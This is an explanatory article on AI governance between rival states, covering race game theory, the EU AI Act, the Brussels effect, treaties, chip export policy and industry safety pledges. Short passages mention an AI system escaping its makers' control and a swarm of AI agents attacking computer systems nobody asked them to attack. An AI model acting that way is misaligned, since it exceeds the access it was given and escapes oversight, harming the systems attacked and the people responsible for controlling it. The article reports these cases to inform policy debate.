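# AI governance among rival states: rights-based rules and the alternatives

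## Why rivalry between states changes the problem of governing AI

AI governance consists of the laws, technical standards, institutions and international agreements through which governments steer how companies and public bodies build and use artificial intelligence. Most of it is domestic. The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation amended in 2026, places legal duties on firms that sell or use AI in the Union. It takes a rights-based approach, in which lawmakers start with the people a system may harm and decide from there what its makers must do. The United States and China, the two leading powers in AI, are outside the EU's legal system. Neither can legislate for the other, and each has reason to consider what it would lose by being cautious if the other is not.

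In a cooperative setting, a party that holds back can expect the others to do the same, usually because some authority can make them. Companies inside the EU compete hard, but a firm that pays for safety tests knows that its competitors face the same rule and the same fines. In a competitive setting, states expect rivals to exploit their restraint, and no authority can enforce promises. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978), a classic article in international relations, traced much of the trouble between states to that missing authority, because without it a policy that rewards everyone if all follow it may ruin a state that follows it alone. The difference between the two settings is one of degree and has little to do with how friendly the states are. Two hostile states can be in a cooperative setting on air traffic and a competitive one on missiles.

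### Careful or fast

Suppose that states A and B each decide, once and without knowing the other's choice, how to develop advanced AI. "Careful" means testing thoroughly and holding back whatever fails. "Fast" means releasing first and testing later. The numbers below are invented. Each cell lists A's payoff first, and higher numbers are better.

| | B careful | B fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
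| **A fast** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If state B is careful, state A gets 3 by being careful too and 5 by going fast. If B goes fast, A gets 0 by being careful and 1 by going fast. A does better by going fast whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both go fast and get 1, although each would have got 3 if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Trust does not help, because even if A were certain that B would be careful, A would still gain by going fast.

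Now suppose that haste by either state can cause an accident that hurts both, such as an AI system escaping its makers' control. If at least one state goes fast, each state's expected loss from such an accident is 3. Subtracting 3 from both payoffs in every cell except the one where both states are careful gives a new table.

| | B careful | B fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A careful** | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |
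| **A fast** | 2, −3 | −2, −2 |

If B is careful, A now prefers to be careful as well (3 against 2). If B is fast, A still prefers to go fast (−2 against −3). This is a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who all eat well if everyone stays at his post but go hungry if one of them runs after a rabbit. It has two stable outcomes. Either both states are careful, or both go fast, which is worse for each of them. Which outcome they reach depends on what each expects the other to do. With these numbers, A should be careful only if it thinks the chance that B will be careful is above one half. If the payoff to a state that is careful alone improves from −3 to −2.5, that threshold falls to one in three. Inspections, early warning and the ability to catch up quickly matter because they make a state more confident that its rival will be careful or reduce the damage if that confidence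 is misplaced.

Scholars disagree about which game fits AI. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), argue for the stag hunt (they call it a trust dilemma), because a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could bring war, loss of control or political upheaval at home. A post on the forum LessWrong, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, gives a formula for when the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. Suppose winning is worth W, disaster is a loss of D, and p is the chance that the winner's AI causes disaster. Racing against a rival who has stopped is then worth (1 − p)W − pD, while stopping together is worth zero, so stopping together is better once p exceeds W/(W + D). That threshold is 10% if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 50% if the two are equal in size.

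*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, reaches a similarly conditional result. Cooperation becomes more stable when states think the harm from haste would exceed the advantage of being first, though even then they may race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) adds a case in which the feared loss is so large that a state does better to pause even if its rival races. These results depend on p and D, which nobody has measured. Governments act on their own estimates, so Washington and Beijing could face different games over the same technology.

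An older article, *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* (1983), called both games usually inadequate as models of conflict between states. Jervis pointed out that leaders who sincerely prefer the good outcome cannot bind their successors to it. He also noted that if a prisoner's dilemma repeats indefinitely, going fast is no longer the only rational choice, since a state can respond to bad conduct in the next round. This works only if each side can tell cooperation from cheating, a condition that Oye stressed in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (1985). It also requires a next round, and a government may not expect one if it thinks the winner of an AI race will dominate for good.

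### Being ahead, and being afraid

So far each state has cared only about its own score. States may also care about relative gains, or being ahead of a rival, because the rival can turn its surplus into military power. Suppose A adds to its own payoff some fraction of its lead over B. In the stag hunt above, going fast against a careful B gives A a payoff of 2 and a lead of 5. Once A gives that lead a weight of more than one fifth, fast beats careful again and the prisoner's dilemma returns. If the accident's expected loss were 6 instead of 3, the weight would have to exceed four fifths for this to happen. If A cared only about its lead, it would ignore the shared accident, since the accident lowers both scores by the same amount.

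Duncan Snidal's *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) shows that concern for rank impedes cooperation between two states, but matters much less when the underlying game is not already a prisoner's dilemma, and less still when there are more than two competitors. So it matters whether AI is really a contest between two states. Turbov argues in *Beyond the AI arms race* (2026) that the two-player picture leaves out most of what is happening. His project analysed 1,041 policy documents from bodies such as the UN, the African Union and the G20, and found them converging on aims like accountability and data protection. This is some evidence against a world split into two camps, but it doesn't show whether either leading power would slow its most advanced work for the sake of those aims.

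In the stag hunt, a state that would much rather be careful may go fast because it fears its rival will, and the rival can see what it does but not why. Jervis described this as the security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes for its own safety make other states less safe. Britain before the First World War needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could raid German trade and seize German colonies, whatever Britain intended. With AI, a government might fund bigger data centres and relax its testing rules only because it fears falling behind. Its rival then thinks it less likely that this government will be careful. In the example above, once the rival puts that probability below one half, it goes fast too, and the first government's fear looks justified.

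Planners can also persuade themselves to compete by overlooking the option of mutual restraint. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 on building a railway towards the border of Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum compared the cases in which Britain built, Russia built, or both did, and recommended building, but it never mentioned the possibility that neither would.

The United States and China may not yet be caught in such a spiral, despite the phrase "AI race". In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme to reach human-level AI first, modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb. Yet Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, see little sign in China's public statements or behaviour that it is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They warn that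 China may feel compelled to try if Americans keep insisting that the race is on. Public behaviour is weak evidence, since a government that was racing would have reason to hide it, and this uncertainty about a rival's intentions drives a security dilemma.

### Three ways of regulating at home

Rival states also disagree about what regulation is for. *Digital Empires* (2023), by the Columbia legal scholar Anu Bradford, distinguishes three models. The American model is market-driven. It protects free speech and incentives to innovate, and the government is expected to step in mainly for national security. China's model is state-driven. The government uses technology for growth and political control, and for years it regulated technology companies lightly while they carried out surveillance and censorship on its behalf. The European model is rights-driven. Public authorities intervene to protect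 privacy, dignity and democratic institutions from both companies and the state. Critics blame the American model for surveillance by business, the Chinese model for repression, and the European model for a shortage of successful technology firms.

Bradford warns that every model contains elements of the other two, and for AI the labels can be badly misleading. China has issued rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, generative AI and facial recognition, as Emmie Hine recounts in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI's Great Power Paradox*. The label "state-driven" may obscure this by suggesting a government that gives its developers a free hand so long as they serve national goals. *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (Du, 2025), a doctoral thesis, coded policy documents from 2017 to 2024 and found that binding legislation made up 37.9% of the references to regulatory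 approaches in the Chinese texts. A count of references does not measure enforcement, but this one is inconsistent with the idea that China leaves AI unregulated.

The label "rights-driven" needs a similar correction. Much of the AI Act is product-safety law, built like the EU's rules for lifts or medical devices. The maker of a high-risk system must assess its dangers, document how it works and show that it meets the requirements before putting it on the market. Protecting fundamental rights is among the law's purposes, but it gives individuals few new rights they can invoke themselves. Successive US administrations have restricted exports and investment in advanced technology, so "market-driven" understates the state's role in the United States.

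A larger limit of the scheme is that all three models describe how a government treats companies and citizens under its own jurisdiction. None of them, taken alone, covers what a government should do about a developer in a rival state that its courts cannot reach.

### Training, chips and FLOP

A government's ability to control AI abroad depends partly on how developers make it. A modern AI model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called parameters, which are set through training. During training, a computer repeatedly feeds the model text or other data in small pieces (tokens), compares its output with the desired result, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. The most capable general-purpose models at any time are known as frontier models, and training one takes an enormous amount of arithmetic.

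The unit of that arithmetic is the FLOP, a single operation such as a multiplication or addition. As a rule of thumb, training the common type of language model takes six operations per parameter per token, roughly two to produce the output and four to work out the corrections. A model with 500 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, would therefore need about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If a specialised chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves 40% of that in practice, 20,000 such chips would finish the job in about six weeks, and 100 chips would need almost 24 years. Running a model for its users also takes computing power, generally called compute, so access to chips limits how widely a state can use its AI as well.

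Chips are physical goods that somebody has to make, ship, install and power, so a government can count them and forbid their sale. They also come from few suppliers. Hine puts the American company Nvidia's share of the market for graphics processors, the main type of AI chip, at 92%, and factories in Taiwan make a large share of the world's advanced chips. China has leverage too, because it processes about 90% of the world's rare earths, minerals that the electronics industry needs. In 2025 it eased its restrictions on exporting them in a deal under which the United States again allowed Nvidia to sell China a chip called the H20.

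Ideas are harder to control than chips. A better training method can cross a border in a published paper or in an engineer's head, and once it has spread no government can take it back. A finished model is a file that a thief can copy. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and they expect better algorithms eventually to let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware. If they are right, controls on chips will work only for a time, and how long is uncertain. Counting chips also does not reveal what their owner is doing with them. Still, chips are the most tangible part of AI that one state can observe or withhold from another, which is why many proposals for governing AI between rivals begin with them.

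European law starts instead from the person affected and the product on the market. Bradford argues, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *After the Fall of the American Digital Empire*, that the more consequential choice now emerging is between European and Chinese rules, which would make the EU central to the contest. The tables above suggest a reason for doubt, since a rule that binds only the careful state may leave it in the worst cell. The open questions are whether European rules can transfer to a setting where the main rival has a different system of government and no court has authority over both, and what governments and scholars have proposed instead.

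## Rights-based rules that spread through a large market

The EU's answer to rivalry is to bind foreign developers that want its customers, which requires no agreement between states. The EU has about 450 million people. A company in California or Shenzhen that sells to them must follow European law, and it may then find it cheaper to follow that law everywhere. Other governments that need rules can copy the European text, also without consent from Washington or Beijing. António Costa, who chairs meetings of the EU's national leaders as president of the European Council, made a version of this argument after their Dublin summit of 13 November 2026. According to InfoCom's *Η ΕΕ βάζει στο τραπέζι τη χρηματοδότηση ευρωπαϊκών μοντέλων AI* (2026), he said that experience with the AI Act allows the EU to help shape international standards, and he named the G7, the G20 and the United Nations as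 places to do it.

### What the AI Act requires

The Act grades uses of AI by the harm they could do to people, and Article 5 bans the most harmful ones. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, lists nine banned practices, among them social scoring, harmful manipulation, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the untargeted scraping of facial images. The newest ban, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, applies from 2 December 2026. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) puts the maximum fine for a banned practice at €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

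High-risk systems are ones that lawmakers want to allow but consider capable of serious harm to health, safety or rights. Examples include software that scores exams, decides who gets a loan or helps a surgeon operate. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, and fewer fall on the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Article 27 requires some deployers to assess the system's impact on fundamental rights before first using it. They must record whom the system will affect, how long and how often they will use it, what harm it could do, who will oversee it and what they will do if something goes wrong. They must then notify the authorities. This duty covers public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and organisations that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance, but it does not cover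 most private employers.

Article 50 deals with deception. Providers must make sure people know when they are talking to a machine, and mark synthetic images, sound and text in a form that other software can detect. Anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose that it is one.

A separate chapter of the Act covers general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Their developers must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which are presumed to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The 500-billion-parameter model in the earlier example took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, three times the threshold. Its developer would have to notify the Commission within two weeks, but could argue that the model does not pose such a risk. If that failed, the developer would have to test the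 model, including by attacking it, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Training compute is only a proxy for danger, so the Commission can also designate models below the threshold. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

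### A hiring system from Texas

A company in Texas or Shenzhen with no office in Europe comes under the EU AI Act if it sells a Spanish supermarket chain software that reads CVs and ranks applicants. Running the software on computers outside the EU would not exempt the company, because the Act also covers foreign providers whose systems produce output for use in the EU.

The company first has to check for banned features. If the software also judged candidates' moods from video interviews, it would break the ban on emotion recognition in the workplace, which the Commission reads as covering job applicants. The company then has to work out whether the system is high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use, with an exception for software that performs only a narrow procedural task, such as converting CVs into a single format. The exception never applies to software that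 profiles people, and ranking applicants on their personal records is very likely to count as profiling. Having a human manager make the final choice would not change the classification, because the Commission's draft guidelines, as Legal 500 notes, treat human oversight as a requirement for high-risk systems.

Before the sale, the company must set up a process for finding and reducing risks, examine its training data for bias, write technical documentation, build in automatic logs, design the software so that a person can understand and override it, and reach suitable levels of accuracy and security. For hiring systems, the company assesses its own compliance and needs no outside approval. It signs a declaration, attaches the CE mark (the label also used on toys and machines), registers the system in an EU database and appoints a representative in the EU for the authorities to contact. After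 the sale, it must monitor how the system performs and report serious incidents.

The supermarket has to put trained staff in charge of oversight, keep the logs, and tell both its workers' representatives and the applicants that it is using the system. If it rejects an applicant based on the ranking, the applicant can demand an explanation of the software's role, which is one of the few individual rights in the Act. A city council that bought the same software would also have to carry out a fundamental-rights impact assessment, but the supermarket does not.

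Since the 2026 amendment, these high-risk duties apply only from 2 December 2027. A system already on the market by then is exempt unless its maker significantly changes the design, but systems that public authorities use must comply by a later deadline. A company that broke these rules could be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. If the Texan company had a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum fine would be €60 million, however little of its business came from Spain. For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum is the lower of the two figures.

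### From one market to all of them

Nothing so far requires the company to treat an applicant in Ohio as it treats one in Madrid. It may do so anyway, a possibility Bradford named the "Brussels effect". The effect is de facto when firms voluntarily apply EU rules worldwide, and de jure when other states copy the rules into law. In *EU AI Act*, Greenleaf distinguishes both from the law's direct reach over foreign firms and from the spread of European rules through treaties and technical standards.

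*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) gives the most detailed early forecast for AI, based on the Commission's 2021 proposal. In its account, a firm decides whether Europe is still worth serving and, if so, whether to sell the European version elsewhere too. To take invented figures, suppose the Texan company would earn €100 million a year outside Europe with a lighter version of its software and €97 million with the European version, because some customers dislike the extra steps. Selling the European version there would also add €2 million a year in costs. The company should then sell one version everywhere if maintaining two would cost it more than €5 million a year. The cost of redesigning the software for Europe doesn't affect this choice, because the company has to pay it either way. Rules that impose a one-time cost, such as setting up risk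 management, are therefore more likely to spread beyond Europe than rules that add a cost for every customer.

Bradford gives five conditions for the Brussels effect: a large market, the capacity to regulate, strict rules, targets that cannot move to another jurisdiction, and products that firms cannot easily vary by market. Frontier models and hiring systems meet these conditions to different degrees.

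Siegmann and Anderljung estimate that the EU makes up 15% or more of the global AI market. That is large enough that firms would not leave lightly, but most sales are still elsewhere, which gives firms a reason to build a second version of their products. They add that EU rules need multinational firms to spread, and spread best when there are few of them. Frontier AI fits these conditions well, but hiring software fits them less well, because a vendor that sells in only one country does not take EU rules to other markets.

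Regulatory capacity means the expertise to write workable rules and the power to punish those who break them. The AI Office, part of the Commission, holds that power over the most capable models and can now also inspect certain AI systems. Oversight of hiring systems depends more on national authorities, and delays in setting these up were among the official reasons for postponing the high-risk rules. On paper, the EU is better placed to supervise a few frontier developers than thousands of employers and their suppliers.

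European rules must also be stricter than those elsewhere in at least some respects, or firms abroad would have nothing to adopt. The checks that the EU requires before a hiring system can be sold are probably stricter than those in most countries. Whether its rules for frontier models are stricter depends on where else the developer sells. Siegmann and Anderljung thought the United States unlikely to regulate more strictly than the EU, but they expected China to do so in some areas, and by 2022 it already had for recommendation algorithms. They also assumed that a product built for Europe is legal everywhere else. If Chinese law requires a chatbot to suppress an answer that another country's law protects, the developer cannot offer the same version in both countries.

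The European market for hiring software is hard to escape because a job in Lyon cannot move to Texas. Europeans who want a frontier model also have few local alternatives. Hürriyet Daily News' *EU leaders to discuss AI at summit next week* (2026) describes Mistral, the leading European developer, as lagging behind its American and Chinese competitors. Developers have more freedom than their customers, since they can launch late in Europe or not at all. The EU's AI Act also barely applies to a model that a developer uses only inside its own laboratory abroad. This is a serious gap if the most dangerous systems in a race are never sold.

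Whether a firm can split its product depends on how deep the required change goes. Siegmann and Anderljung call a change to the foundations of a system "early forking". If the Texan company has to retrain its software on better data, also maintaining the old version may cost more than it earns. If it only has to notify applicants and add a human reviewer, it can do that for European customers alone. Hardly any developer would pay to train a frontier model twice, so requirements that affect training, or the testing of the model itself, benefit users everywhere. Access is much easier to divide. In June 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News, the US government cut off all foreign countries from the most powerful models of the American developer Anthropic for two weeks. A developer that can exclude users by country can presumably also vary its filters and labels that way.

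Siegmann and Anderljung concluded that a de facto effect was plausible for hiring systems, if customers came to see compliance as a mark of quality and the industry was not too regional. For general-purpose models they thought it likely in some cases, depending partly on whether the final law would cover such models, which it now does. They expected little effect from the bans. Their forecast for China, which matters most to the question of rivalry, was that a de facto effect was less likely there than in the United States. The dominant Chinese technology companies mostly did not operate abroad, and a firm with no European customers has no reason to make the calculation above. Those that did operate abroad tended to have separate products already.

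They were more hopeful that Beijing would copy some European law. China's 2021 data protection law protects citizens from companies much as the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, does, but it does not protect them from the state, and they expected the same limit in rules for AI. Smaller countries with close trade ties to the EU and no large AI companies to object seemed more likely to copy EU law. A copied law may still change little. More than a dozen countries followed the EU's 1985 directive on liability for defective products, yet the directive produced few significant court cases in the EU itself.

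In a rival account, the EU is one regulator among many. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, argues that the risks of AI are too uncertain for any government to know the right rules in advance. He expects governments, including the EU, to try different rules, watch each other and borrow what works. He argues that the AI Act fits this account because much of it prescribes procedures and leaves the substance open. If he is right, other states may take ideas from the EU without accepting that it sets a global standard.

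### The treaty route

The EU can also promote rights-based rules by negotiating. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened a Framework Convention on AI for signature on 5 September 2024. Eunews reported that Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, greeted it with the words "The European Artificial Intelligence Act goes global". The treaty is much less specific than the Act. It obliges governments to ensure that AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but largely lets them choose how.

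Each party to the Council of Europe's AI convention (2024) must apply it to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For other companies, a party can apply the same principles or take "other appropriate measures". Norway chose to apply the principles and Ukraine chose other measures. The EU has declared that it will apply the principles through the AI Act. Parties must assess the risks of AI systems to human rights, consider bans on uses they find incompatible with those rights, and give people enough information to contest a decision. The treaty does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. A conference of the parties will review their reports, but it is not a court and cannot impose penalties.

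The Council of Europe says the convention was drafted by its 46 members, the EU and 11 other countries, including the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Mexico. All of them may join. TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence* quotes the Council of Europe's statement on adopting the text, which described the treaty as "also open to non-European countries". A country that took no part in the drafting, such as China, needs an invitation, which can come only after the treaty has entered into force and only if every party consents.

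The treaty has not yet entered into force. In late October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed the EU and 20 states as signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026. The convention needs four more ratifications to reach the required five, and at least three must come from members of the Council of Europe, which does not include the EU. No EU country has signed in its own name, so the remaining ratifications are most likely to come from states such as Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

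Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) offers two reasons for the delay. Ratifying takes parliamentary votes and legal reviews, and governments may be wary of the conference of the parties, which could gradually build shared expectations of what the treaty demands. Signing already gives them a reputation for supporting human rights and commits them to much less than ratifying does, although international law forbids a signatory to defeat a treaty's purpose before ratifying.

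### Why keep to rights when a rival does not

Defenders of European rules would want them even if the rules had no effect outside the EU. The European Commission argues that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system reached a decision, so a person who loses a job or a public benefit may be unable to tell whether the treatment was fair. Rules that let people challenge such decisions give some legitimacy to the authority behind them. This reason holds whatever China does, because an unfair rejection harms an applicant in Lyon just as much when another government treats its own applicants worse.

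Defenders also deny that rights slow a country down. Costa called clear oversight a condition of public trust in AI, and people who trust AI may adopt it sooner. Bradford has suggested that the EU could gain a commercial advantage if consumers prefer applications that meet high standards. Crum adds that companies cannot create enough trust by themselves and need the state to vouch for them. This mechanism is reasonable, but there is little evidence for it. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning* cites von der Leyen's figures that 37% of EU businesses used AI in 2025, compared with 66% in Finland. Finnish firms are subject to the same AI Act as other EU firms, so something else must explain much of the difference.

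There is also a diplomatic argument for these rules. Many governments have yet to choose a model, and a working example of AI under democratic control gives them an alternative to copying China or letting American companies decide. Bradford expects the European model to prevail over the American one among democracies, although she sees China's gaining ground elsewhere. However, Crum reports Almada and Radu's objection that the Act's reliance on product-safety law compromises its aim of protecting fundamental rights. If they are right, countries that adopt similar rules would also adopt this weakness.

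The deepest claim is that if democracies compete with China because they want people to live under governments that answer to them, a democracy that adopts mass surveillance or social scoring in order to win has given up what it was competing for. The payoff tables in the previous section leave this out, because they count only the results of the race. Suppose state A adds a value r to its payoff whenever it is careful, because it regards protecting its people as worthwhile in itself. In the first table, if B is careful, A now gets 3 + r from being careful and 5 from going fast. If B is fast, A gets r from being careful and 1 from going fast. When r is greater than 2, A should be careful whatever B does, so it has a reason to keep its own rules. But B's payoffs have not changed, so B has no reason to adopt those rules and still goes fast.

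A critic who accepts the premise could still argue for giving up some protection now, if that would prevent a hostile state from becoming dominant and ending rights everywhere. The strength of this argument depends largely on how likely that dominance is, whether the protection would slow the country down, and which rule is at stake. A European government that introduced social scoring to keep up with China would surrender part of what it was defending, but it could let the Texan company file shorter documentation without doing so. A large part of the AI Act is closer to the documentation requirements than to the ban on social scoring.

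## Keeping ahead of the rival by selling technology or by denying it

A government that doubts its rival will ever be careful can try to get so far ahead that the rival's choices matter less. Staying ahead has been the main aim of American AI policy under both Joe Biden and Donald Trump, but its supporters disagree about how to do it. Some want American companies to sell chips and models almost everywhere, so that the world comes to depend on them. Others want democracies to keep the best chips from China and use the time gained to make AI safer.

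### Winning by selling

Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, traces part of the disagreement to different ideas of the AI race. In his account, Biden's officials saw a race that the United States could lead but might never win, so they slowed China's frontier development where they could and promoted safety at home. Trump's officials think that somebody will win, and on 23 July 2025 they published an AI Action Plan titled *Winning the Race*. If the winner will dominate the world, the present division between American and Chinese technology systems is temporary, and what matters is which one survives.

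The plan came with an order creating the American AI Exports Program, which promotes the use of "full-stack" American AI abroad, according to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*. A stack is everything a customer needs to run AI, from chips and data centres to models and the applications built on them. Under the order, groups of companies propose full-stack packages for foreign buyers, and the government can support those it selects with loans and guarantees. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, described the goal as "maximizing tokens inferenced by American models running on American hardware". In other words, he would judge success by how much of the world's everyday use of AI runs on American technology.

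The argument that use brings influence depends on the cost of switching. Suppose a bank in Jakarta builds its customer service on American models and chips. Its engineers learn the accompanying software and write their own programs around it. A Chinese supplier later offers a system that would save the bank $2 million a year but cost $10 million to move to. The bank would need five years to recover that money, and both products will have changed by then, so it will probably keep the American system. These figures are invented, but if thousands of organisations face similar ones, American companies earn the revenue to develop their next products, and other people adopt their technical practices as standards. Chinese companies lack the sales they need to bring their costs down. Washington also gains some leverage, because customers need new chips every few years.

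American Global Strategies, an advisory firm that draws on former national security officials, makes this case most fully in its strategy paper *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China*. The firm expects the winner to be whoever innovates and gains customers fastest, and it expects quantity and price to matter as well as performance. It sees China as a formidable seller, with low production costs, half the world's AI engineers and powerful models that it gives away. The firm warns that within a few years China could offer developing countries a complete AI stack that ties them to Chinese technical standards.

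If so, refusing to sell may backfire. Buyers who cannot get American chips have a reason to fund alternatives, and as those alternatives improve, each restriction hurts China less and American exporters more. American Global Strategies welcomed Trump's decision in May 2025 to withdraw a Biden rule on the spread of AI chips, and it suggests that controls on general-purpose AI technology "may already have outlived their usefulness". It also wants a pause of five to ten years on conflicting state AI laws, because it regards overregulation as America's main handicap. However, the firm does not estimate how much faster China would advance with American chips than without them. If the difference is large, selling to China could erase the American lead it is supposed to protect.

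Few people on this side would sell everything. American Global Strategies accepts narrow controls on technology that would meaningfully threaten American security, and the administration's own Action Plan recommended enforcing chip controls more strictly and closing loopholes in the rules on chipmaking equipment. The two sides mostly disagree about how advanced a chip Chinese companies should be allowed to buy.

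The best-known advocate of selling technology to rivals was Jensen Huang, the co-founder of Nvidia. Parekh (2026) recounts in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* that Huang also dissented in September 2026 when other company heads endorsed slower development. On 12 November 2026 Nvidia announced that he had resigned with immediate effect. He left after reports of a relationship with a businesswoman whom US authorities suspect of spying for Beijing. Beijing denies the spying allegation. According to Onmanorama's *Nvidia CEO and co-founder Jensen Huang steps down* (2026), his departure could have far-reaching consequences for chip export policy, given his close ties with Trump and his efforts to keep the Chinese market open.

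### The White House Accord

Even a country that sells AI as fast as it can must deal with the danger that its own systems misbehave. The Trump administration's answer is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed, as did OpenAI's president. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended without signing.

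The companies promised four layers of checks. They will monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, particularly in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and prevent them from unintentionally hacking other systems. An internal team will test whether this monitoring works, and an external auditor or evaluator will assess it independently. An independent board committee will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems they reveal.

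One argument for this approach is that developers know their own systems best and can change a safety procedure faster than a parliament can amend a law. The accord's text, reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, also covers monitoring during training, before a company sells anything. For models that never leave an American laboratory, this promise goes further than the EU's AI Act. The signatories also accepted that it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

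However, a company that breaks its promise faces none of the Act's fines. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the document provides neither a common auditor nor a single testing method, so two companies could report clean audits after very different examinations. If an auditor found a serious danger and the board decided to continue anyway, the Accord would give nobody outside the company any power to stop it. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". No signatory undertook to slow down, so at best the Accord makes a disaster less likely at a given pace of development.

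### A coalition that holds chips back

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also signed the Accord, but he has a different strategy for staying ahead. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would secure the AI supply chain, develop quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would use its advantage to build military superiority and offer the benefits of AI to a growing number of countries that support it. Eventually, he argued, even its adversaries would be better off accepting the offer than competing.

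A few months later the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to the performance of leading American models at a lower cost. Many people took this as proof that chip controls had failed, but Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the controls had become more important for keeping democracies ahead. A cheaper method also lets whoever has the most chips do more with them.

Denying chips to a rival is supposed to let a state be more cautious at home. In the stag hunt of the first section, a state facing a fast rival got −3 by being careful and −2 by going fast. A state with a long lead can test its models for months without being overtaken, so it loses less by being careful alone. Once a lead raises that payoff above −2, the state does best to be careful whatever its rival does. A lead does not protect the state from an accident that its rival causes. Denial has an advantage over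 selling in this respect, because a rival with fewer chips is less able to build a system that causes an accident.

In an interview with the newsletter ChinaTalk, Amodei agreed with critics of safety legislation that China would overtake the United States if Americans simply slowed down. But he suggested that if export controls gave the United States a lead of about two years, American developers might spend about six months of it making their systems safe. He added that the plan "may be futile".

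By September 2026, Amodei wanted to slow the development of frontier AI. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for the change in his position. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risks if developers used it well. He thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to show researchers what goes wrong in powerful ones.

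His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access like an employee's, so that they can check its training methods as well as its finished models. Companies in democratic countries then agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast they advance. Some of this would need government support, because the law makes it hard for competitors to coordinate in this way. Finally, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately.

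The slower pace is not supposed to help China catch up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei also backed restrictions on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of another developer's model. Amodei (2026) kept this combination in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November. He called for talks with China "while also holding the line on export controls", and rejected a complete halt, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

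Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) proposes a coalition in which the United States and its allies would make three commitments. They would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of safe AI with other countries, and prevent states outside the coalition from undercutting it, mainly by controlling chips. The commitments depend on one another. If the allies regulate themselves without controlling chips, reckless development may move abroad. Chip controls without shared benefits would give excluded countries a strong reason to build a rival supply chain. And a coalition that did not regulate itself would struggle to convince others that it was withholding chips for safety.

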